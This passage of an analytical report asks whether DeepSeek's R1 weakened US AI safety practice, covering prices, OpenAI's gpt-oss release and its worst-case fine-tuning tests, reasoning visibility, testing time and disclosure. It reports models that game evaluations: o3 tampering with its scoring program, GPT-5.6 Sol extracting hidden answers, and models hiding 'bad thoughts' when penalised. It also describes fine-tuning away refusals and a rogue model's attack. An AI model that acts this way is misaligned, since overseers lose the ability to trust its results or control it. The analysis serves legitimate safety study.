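Some customers did leave American developers. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. The table gives Taboga's estimates of weekly use on OpenRouter, which show when such losses became large. Its four American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
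|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The American companies' share of use on OpenRouter fell by only two percentage points in the year after R1. It then collapsed over six months, long after R1 was new, though use of their models kept growing and reached 39 times its January 2025 level. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, so the American companies may have lost less share among businesses that buy from them directly.

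Anthropic therefore did not have to match the price of its much cheaper new competitor, which makes it hard to argue that R1's price left Anthropic unable to pay for safety work.

### From thinner margins to smaller safety budgets

R1's low price could have weakened safeguards only if it led companies to cut prices, earn less and then spend less on safety. The evidence that it led to price cuts is mixed, and there is less evidence that earnings or safety spending fell as a result.

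A lower price need not mean lower earnings. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to produce them, so it keeps $6. If it then cuts both its costs and its price by 80%, it keeps $1.20 and has to sell five times as many tokens to earn as much as before. On OpenRouter, use of the four companies' closed models rose almost 14-fold in the first year, which would have been more than enough. But if the company lowers its price to $2 while its costs stay at $4, it loses $2 on every million tokens, and selling more increases the loss.

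The answer depends heavily on whether costs fell. OpenAI said they had when it cut o3's price, and again in July 2026, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had also put pressure on the company. OpenAI's explanation is not enough to settle the question, because a company would rather advertise its efficiency than admit to competitive pressure. Epoch AI thought thinner margins might explain some of the general fall in prices but found no clear evidence of it. Du attributes nearly all of the fall to better software and model design, but that estimate is whatever remains after accounting for hardware, so it could include the effect of thinner margins. Taboga warns that margins may shrink at companies that mostly sell access to models, but does not measure this.

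A company can also fund safety work with money it raises, not only with what it earns from selling tokens. One that can raise enough for a project the size of Stargate can afford safety testers even if it sells tokens at a loss. Whether it hires them depends more on what its managers and investors want than on what it earns per token.

Epoch AI, Du and Taboga studied prices and use but not safety spending or staff numbers, so their data can't show that a price cut reduced either. OpenAI had reportedly lost nearly half of its staff on long-term risks by August 2024, before R1 and before all the OpenAI price cuts in the table. A proper test of the argument would need a developer's safety budget and safety staff numbers from before and after a price cut, along with the number of models those staff had to test.

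If low prices weaken safeguards, the effect should appear first in those that add a cost to every request, such as a filter that checks each answer. When the price of an answer falls by 80% and the cost of checking it stays the same, the check uses five times as large a share of the revenue from that answer. Pre-release tests cost the same no matter how many tokens the company later sells, so growing sales make them easier to afford.

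## Did US companies open their models, and was that less safe?

Open releases matter more for safety than anything R1 did to prices, because a company can reverse a price cut but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI published two open language models in August 2025, its first in nearly six years, and R1 was probably part of the reason. Anthropic kept its models closed. Meta, the main American advocate of open models, closed its best one in 2026 but later changed its mind.

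### OpenAI's path to gpt-oss

On 30 January 2025, three days after the sell-off, Altman told an audience in Washington that R1's importance was "wildly overstated" (The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*). The next day, in the Reddit session where he said OpenAI's lead would shrink, a user asked about releasing model weights. Altman answered that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority", according to the text Willison reproduced. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to DeepSeek, although Altman did not mention DeepSeek in that answer.

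Altman announced on 31 March that OpenAI would release an open model within months. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, asked people in the industry why. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, did not see the decision as a big reaction to DeepSeek. Some customers, such as banks, want to keep their data on their own machines, and OpenAI had nothing to sell them. Rao also thought OpenAI wanted to take influence away from Meta. Altman seemed to confirm this by mocking Meta's licence, which restricts services with more than 700 million monthly users. Both motives existed before R1, though R1 may have made them more urgent.

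OpenAI had previously argued against open models on the grounds that Chinese firms might use its technology to improve their own. Now Chris Lehane, its policy chief, argued that "U.S.-led democratic AI" needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over China's. Since OpenAI cited competition with China in defense of both positions, its statements about China are weak evidence of why it changed course.

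The model was due in June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported that Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". In July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). He wrote that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). The safety explanation is believable because OpenAI later published a detailed account of unusual tests, although a company may prefer to blame safety tests when a model isn't ready.

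OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it did almost as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models. The smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

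R1 probably contributed to this change of policy. Altman admitted the mistake 11 days after R1's release, when developers were praising it as an open competitor. But OpenAI was already discussing whether to release open models, and Meta and corporate customers were pushing it in that direction. The Trump administration announced its support for open models in July 2025, too late to explain the March decision. Without R1, OpenAI might well have released an open model anyway, perhaps later.

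### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this describes only the model as released, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. They studied how dangerous a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing could make gpt-oss.

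The researchers tested what an attacker could do with the larger model. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release either version.

The team compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The team also compared the biology results with three Chinese open models: R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1; Moonshot AI's Kimi K2; and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

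In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the best open model, by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open models, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

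In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and every version scored below o3. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. The low scores are only somewhat reassuring, because developers are trying to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers.

The team also found that one safeguard had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut.

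Wallace and colleagues admit that their tests only approximate real misuse and that a more skilled attacker might draw more harmful capability from the model. They also didn't retrain the Chinese models, so they underestimated how dangerous those could become, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. OpenAI later explained that it wanted a review rather than a repeat of the tests because the training took so many resources. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

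METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations, but not the one to explain what results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model was to those thresholds.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider a richer actor, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an earlier draft, but METR says its conclusions did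 not change.

### How rivals' models make a release easier to justify

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the tests. In the model card, OpenAI concluded that these two models were so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The two Chinese releases had therefore reduced the added risk of releasing gpt-oss, without making gpt-oss itself any safer.

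This comparison is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, since attackers could download a rival model instead. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, arguing that a developer can do little once the weights are out. But that is at least as good a reason to assess how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, since nobody can withdraw the rival models either.

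Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose open models become dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, the best one available scores 40, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most 4 points more than the best existing one. After five releases, the best open model could score 60, though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

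Models with similar scores may also differ in how easy they are to use. R1 has almost six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so it needs much more hardware. More people can run a model that fits on one chip, including people with bad intentions. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors their scores leave out.

OpenAI had a motive to emphasise its rivals' strength in its risk assessment, because strong competitors made its own release look safer. When it launched gpt-oss, it declined to publish general benchmark comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), but the risk assessment compared the models in detail.

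OpenAI's internal safety group had concluded that even the retrained model was below High, so gpt-oss would have passed without the comparison to Chinese models. The marginal risk argument will matter more when a company wants to release a model that fails such an absolute test, and some companies have since added it to their safety frameworks.

### Showing the model's reasoning

R1 also showed the reasoning it wrote before each answer, which Taboga describes as unusual at the time. Within weeks, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, and anyone who runs gpt-oss can read all of its reasoning.

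Such text can help people supervise a model, because a plan to cheat may appear in the reasoning before it affects the answer. That works only if the developer hasn't trained the reasoning to look good. OpenAI's researchers had found that if they penalised a model for "bad thoughts", it could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss without directly rewarding or penalising its reasoning.

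The launch post gives an example. The instructions forbid the model to use the word "5" in any form. When a user asks it to count to five, it answers "1, 2, 3, 4" and then "about 4.9", but it writes the forbidden number repeatedly in its reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning can see what the model is avoiding and why.

Unfiltered reasoning can also contain false or harmful statements, so OpenAI tells software developers not to show it directly to their users. A company that shows reasoning to users will want it to be polite and accurate, but training the model to reason that way makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Companies can mostly avoid this problem by showing users a summary while monitors read the original, but then outsiders can't check the original.

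Competitors can use the text too. Taboga considers reasoning the most valuable material for distillation and notes that developers hide or summarise it partly for that reason. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusations remain contested.

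Taboga doubts that copying a model in this way works as well as people assume. If the copy has a small chance *ε* of departing from the original's path at each step, then over *T* steps

chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If the error rate per step, *ε*, is 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. A copy trained only on the original's successful work has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so it should do worst on long tasks. The formula assumes that the steps are independent, and a competitor can use its own reinforcement learning to teach the copy to recover. Still, the calculation suggests that distillation works better for short answers than for long tasks.

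Distillation affects safety mainly by shortening the front-runner's lead, which in the race model leaves less time for precautions. Altman seemed relaxed about it in January 2025, saying "People will distill our models" and "Whatever, that's fine." At the time, OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had distilled its models, and OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its models' outputs to build competing ones.

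OpenAI limited what competitors could learn from gpt-oss. According to Goldman, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that OpenAI had used only publicly known components. gpt-oss was also well behind OpenAI's best model. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz was glad that the company had stopped at 120 billion parameters, because smaller models carry less risk of misuse and distillation.

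### Meta, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic

R1 did not push all American developers towards openness. Even Meta, which had seemed the least likely to retreat from it, kept Muse Spark closed when it released the model on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark was Meta's first model after an expensive reorganisation, and Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, whose founder now led its AI work, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). That gave Meta a strong commercial reason not to give the results away. Zuckerberg said later Muse models would include open ones, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported.

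Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, four months later, on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026)) and runs on a personal computer. With the release, Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States, so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026)). He did so less than a month after Kimi K3 came out, so K3 is more likely than R1 to have influenced him.

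On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented it as an answer to Chinese developers. The licence limits commercial use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received extra safety training because of its open weights and met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the model but promised to release the full evaluation report later. Meta could no longer withdraw the weights if outsiders found a problem in that report, whereas the developer of a closed model could still act on it.

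Google and Nvidia changed less. Google offers small open models called Gemma and keeps its main Gemini models closed. Taboga lists Gemma among the American releases that followed R1, but Google had introduced it in 2024, so this policy predates R1. Nvidia releases open models called Nemotron and publishes training data and instructions for some of them. It earns its money from chips, so it benefits when people have more free models to run.

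Anthropic did not open its Claude models. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) grouped Anthropic with OpenAI and Google as rivals that had not taken Meta's approach. That is accurate for their strongest models, but OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma.

| Developer | Before R1 | From R1 to mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
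|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No open language model since GPT-2 in 2019 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Strongest models closed |
| Meta | Llama models open | Llama 4 open, then Muse Spark closed in April 2026 | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open released |
| Google | Gemma open, Gemini closed | No change | No change |
| Nvidia | Some open models | More Nemotron models | Still releasing open models |
| Anthropic | Closed | Closed | Closed |

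OpenAI is the only company in the table that clearly became more open in the year after R1. R1 also undercut OpenAI's product most directly, while Anthropic, which R1 threatened less, did not change. This modestly supports the idea that R1 influenced OpenAI. Meta became less open, which counts against any broader effect.

### Is an open release a loss of safety?

Once a person runs gpt-oss on their own machine, OpenAI can no longer block them or add a filter, and a determined attacker can train the model to stop refusing requests. The release weakened safeguards compared with OpenAI's practice since 2019, so it counts as erosion, at least for this model.

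One of the model's own protections was also weaker. A business that builds a product on a model gives it instructions that users should not be able to override. When users in one test tried to trick the models into breaking such instructions, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI did not know why gpt-oss-120b did worse. The two models did about equally well against known tricks for getting banned content.

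Open weights also make some safety work possible, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and test it without the company's permission. OpenAI encouraged this by offering $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss. Their findings can improve later models, but OpenAI can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

Defenders may also need open models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model. It could not rely on closed models because they restricted cybersecurity work. This case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, but it is a weaker argument for releasing everything, because attackers can use the same open models and closed developers could instead give vetted defenders fewer restrictions.

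In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg made the broader argument that wide access to AI would keep power in the hands of individuals. He warned that a few companies or governments might otherwise come to control superhuman AI. Meta has struggled to keep up with its closed rivals and would gain from that policy. His concern is still serious, but concentrated power is a different danger from the misuse that OpenAI tested for, and reducing one may increase the other.

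Chinese models reduce both the risks and the benefits of an American release. If Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were nearly as capable as gpt-oss, attackers, researchers and defenders all gained little from it, because they could already use the Chinese models. OpenAI's release mainly helped people who needed a model that runs on modest hardware, or who did not trust a Chinese one.

In 2025 the loss of safety was probably small, because gpt-oss couldn't do much that was dangerous even after retraining. Opening OpenAI's best models a year later would have carried a larger risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said that releasing it required stronger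 safeguards, most of which a company can enforce only on its own servers. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for harm. Without these, anyone who downloaded a model like Astra could remove its refusals, as happened with gpt-oss.

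## Did safety testing shrink and did safety reports come late?

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was rushing the safety tests of its closed models. Eight people told the newspaper that testers had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with months previously, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). In July OpenAI held back gpt-oss for extra safety tests. The April report is the best evidence that a leading American developer took less care in the months after R1, but it is much weaker evidence that R1 was the reason.

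### What the testers said and how OpenAI replied

The article compared current testing with the testing of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, and one person said they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI launched five days after the article appeared. One person who worked on o3's tests said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and called the new approach "reckless".

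The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. The first is that OpenAI promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone trained them for misuse, for example in biology, but did this only with older and weaker models. The second is that it gave testers checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

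OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests, so it needed less time. It described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the released models and pointed out that no common standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to Windows Central, OpenAI accepted that testing took less time but denied that this made the testing worse.

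### Which rivals was OpenAI racing?

News outlets that summarised the article differed in whether they named OpenAI's rivals. The Decoder cited the newspaper's sources as saying that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* listed the same three companies. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, named no rivals.

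Some summaries of the Financial Times article mention DeepSeek, but their writers seem to have added it themselves. Investing.com mentioned Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek in a background sentence that it did not attribute to the Financial Times. Windows Central used DeepSeek as its example of a new competitor. Five days after the original article, TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) singled out open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek as a reason for the cuts to testing. The testers themselves most likely blamed American companies.

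The testers' account supports only part of the erosion reading. If the testers were right about the motive, competition left them with less time, as the race model predicts. But that competition came from OpenAI's existing rivals. xAI, Google and Meta had all launched major models in the eight weeks before the article, so OpenAI would have had reason to hurry even if DeepSeek had never released anything.

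R1 could still have contributed indirectly by making one of those three companies hurry. There is little sign of that at Google, and Meta launched late. The testers knew how many days they had, but their view of the motive deserves less weight because most of them probably did not take part in the decision.

### Testing had already become shorter in 2024

GPT-4 came out almost two years before R1, so a comparison between GPT-4 and o3 can't show when the decline happened. Six months is also an unusual baseline, because it covers the whole period in which people could test GPT-4, while "days" describes the time some testers had with o3. OpenAI had invited outside researchers to test o3 in December 2024, almost four months before launch. The people who complained in April probably meant the time they had with a near-final version.

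OpenAI's models from 2024 are a better comparison. The company reportedly rushed the tests of GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, eight months before R1. According to Windows Central, OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one person said.

OpenAI gave outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, about six weeks with successive versions of o1-preview, from early August to mid-September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). They had about two months with the full o1, from October to early December, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). Both periods were much shorter than six months and included time spent on unfinished versions.

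The complaint about checkpoints also predates R1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the model it released. He found o1's scores on many of the tests for dangerous abilities too low to take seriously. OpenAI described the model it had put through those tests as "near-final".

The same is true of the missing misuse tests. The Decoder lists o1, which came out six weeks before R1, among the models for which OpenAI had published no such results. However, OpenAI said in o1's system card that it had used custom training to bring out the model's abilities, so it may have done more testing than it reported.

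By the end of 2024, testing time had already fallen from months to weeks for at least some models, so R1 could explain only a further fall from weeks to days.

### How long outside evaluators had

METR, the non-profit that later reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, evaluated OpenAI's models before and after R1, so its access to them is a rough indication of whether that further fall happened. The table's three figures for 2025 come from OpenAI's system cards.

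| Model | Launch | Time METR had | What METR worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Reportedly about 10 days | Not established |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not established | An earlier checkpoint, without details of how OpenAI had trained the model to use tools |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint and some of OpenAI's own results |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results |
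| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks | The model's reasoning in some tests, and background information that METR had asked for |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Not established | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's full reasoning |

Before R1, METR reportedly had 10 days with o1-preview. Compared with that baseline, it had 3 fewer days with GPT-4.5 (7 days), a month after R1, but 5 more with o3 (15 days) and 11 more with GPT-5 (21 days). The shorter evaluation of GPT-4.5 was easier to justify because OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model was "not a frontier model", and it did worse than o1 on most tests for dangerous abilities. These are only four figures from one evaluator, but they don't fit a lasting cut that began in January 2025.

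METR did complain that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around it, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. The article later carried a clarification that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for o1. METR's 15 days are also compatible with the Financial Times' report, because other testers may have had much less time.

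METR's work on o1 shows why a few extra days of testing matter. An AI agent needs a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffold, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by incorrect tool use, for example. An evaluator with time for only the first attempt would have concluded that o1 was weak. Short tests of this kind tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

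After R1, OpenAI used human red teamers more in some cases and less in others. For GPT-4.5, it reused difficult prompts from the red teaming of o3-mini and deep research instead of organising a new round with human testers. It explained that these prompts were still informative because its models still did badly on them. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only 51% of one set and 46% of the other.

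Six months later, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card. That averages about 12 hours per person. In one two-week exercise, two outside groups looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. They reported 47 findings, including 10 notable problems. OpenAI fixed some before release and planned further work on others.

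Government testers also kept their access. The American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release, although US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and partial. OpenAI reported in the o3 system card that both institutes also tested early versions of that model. So neither the change of government in Washington nor the arrival of R1 had ended this arrangement by April 2025.

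### Can faster tests and smaller releases explain it?

OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. A computer can put thousands of known dangerous requests to a new model and grade the answers far faster than people can. Microsoft's testers used such a tool to hold almost a million hostile conversations with GPT-5. But Microsoft also assigned more than 70 experts to the job and took several weeks.

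Automation helps most when testers already know what to ask. It is less useful for finding abilities nobody expected, which is what the person who worked on GPT-4 said testers found two months into testing. Someone also has to interpret the results, which has become harder as models have gotten better at cheating on tests.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that the model could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and running more automated tests would not have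 settled which one to believe.

Some models are only small updates, which is a better excuse for testing them less. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step up from GPT-5. It relied partly on its GPT-5 evaluation, which had found that model safe by some margin and concluded that modest further improvements would probably be safe too. If evaluators leave such a margin, a developer can test several small updates less with little loss of safety. But the evaluators still have to trust the developer that each update is small. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about how the new model was trained, without verifying them.

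This excuse does not work for o3, the model behind the complaints in the Financial Times, because a model that does unexpectedly well and cheats needs more testing than usual. METR found that o3 was more capable than other public models and had exceeded what earlier trends predicted. In 5 of 24 attempts at one task, METR caught it tampering with the program that scored its work.

The number of days of testing before launch is also a poor measure of protection against some of the most serious risks. METR pointed out that if it had found GPT-5 to be dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed. Before launch, thieves can steal a model, and staff can use it inside the company for months. A check during training helps more with those risks than another week of testing at the end.

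By this standard, outside evaluation improved in the year after R1. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, could not read o1's reasoning and had to ask the model for short summaries. It could read GPT-5's reasoning, with limits on how much it used. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the organisation's own evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward".

METR has a stake in describing its work this way, and it depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as with the gpt-oss review. METR again says its conclusions did not change, but it warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

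### When the safety reports came out

A developer can test a model properly and still not inform the public. The table shows when developers published their safety reports. "Not established" means there is no reliable publication date to compare with the launch.

| Model | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 8 August 2024, nearly three months later |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
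| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | Same day, mostly about earlier versions |
| **R1 (DeepSeek)** | **20 January 2025** | |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 31 January 2025 | Same day |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | Weeks later, but by 27 February |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | Not established |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Late: still missing in mid-April |
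| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Not established |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Same day |

OpenAI's record was mixed both before and after R1. In the table, two of its three models from before R1 had a report on launch day, as did four of its six from after R1. The longest known delay was for GPT-4o, whose report, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), came out five months before R1.

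OpenAI's handling of deep research and GPT-4.1 still fell short. Paying customers could use deep research for weeks before OpenAI published a report on its risks, even though that report described it as a frontier model. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. But less than seven weeks earlier, in February, OpenAI had also said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and had published a system card for it anyway.

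That change came after R1, but nothing else connects the two. GPT-4.1 mainly improved at coding and following instructions, and OpenAI may have thought a report unnecessary. If so, the decision is worrying for a different reason, because the developer decides which models count as frontier models and therefore which ones it has to report on.

Google's delay was arguably more serious, because many people considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the most capable model available. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the missing safety report broke promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Breaking such a promise counts as erosion under the definition used here. However, R1 is an unlikely cause, because Google's prices and release rate showed no sign of a reaction to it, and withholding a safety report would be an odd way to react on its own.

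Results from outside evaluators began to arrive sooner. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its evaluations. METR published its report on o1 on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the model's launch, but released its reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 on launch day. Its report on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took longer, appearing on 4 April, 39 days after the model's launch.

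### Transparency scores fell, but the test changed

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers since 2023 on how much they disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, covering topics from training data to how people use a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and xAI, scored for the first time, got 14.

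Part of this large decline may come from a change in scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. A company that disclosed exactly as much as the year before could therefore have received a lower score. The decline does span the release of R1, since the scored models included o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, Grok 3 and Claude 4, which all came out after it.

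The group of companies changed as well. Four of the 13 were new: xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney. If all four had scored as low as xAI, the remaining nine would have averaged

(13 × 40 − 4 × 14) / 9 ≈ 52

That is 6 points below the 2024 average, so newcomers with scores like xAI's would explain about two thirds of the 18-point fall. The rest would have to come from stricter indicators, greater secrecy or both.

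The scores also rely on different sources of information. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about their own models, while the researchers compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Those six included Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral. A company can reveal facts that outsiders would not find, so the scores for these six may be too low relative to the others.

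Scores may also have been unusually high in 2024. In the first edition, in 2023, the best of ten companies scored only 54 and the worst 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 2024 average was higher than any of those scores. Scores that had risen so quickly could fall for many reasons, including companies losing interest in the index.

The index is also a loose measure of safety. Xiong and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. A developer worried about competitors has good commercial reasons to keep its training data and computing power secret, and R1 may have strengthened those reasons by showing how quickly a rival could catch up. A company could then disclose less about how it builds its models while still testing them as carefully as before.

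Mistral's score fell too, although the change of government in Washington affected it less directly than Meta. Pressure on developers may have been international, or the stricter indicators may simply have lowered everyone's score. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scoring the 2024 models again using the 2025 indicators. Even then, one edition before R1 and one after it would not be enough to show whether disclosure began to fall in January 2025 or at some other point between the two editions.

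## Written safety policies and what they say about rivals

On 15 April 2025, less than three months after R1's release and the day before the launch of o3, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. One clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless. Anthropic had written a similar clause before DeepSeek previewed R1, and R1 was almost certainly too weak to trigger either one, though OpenAI's clause is the kind that people who feared an erosion of safety standards would have expected.

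### How OpenAI's clause works

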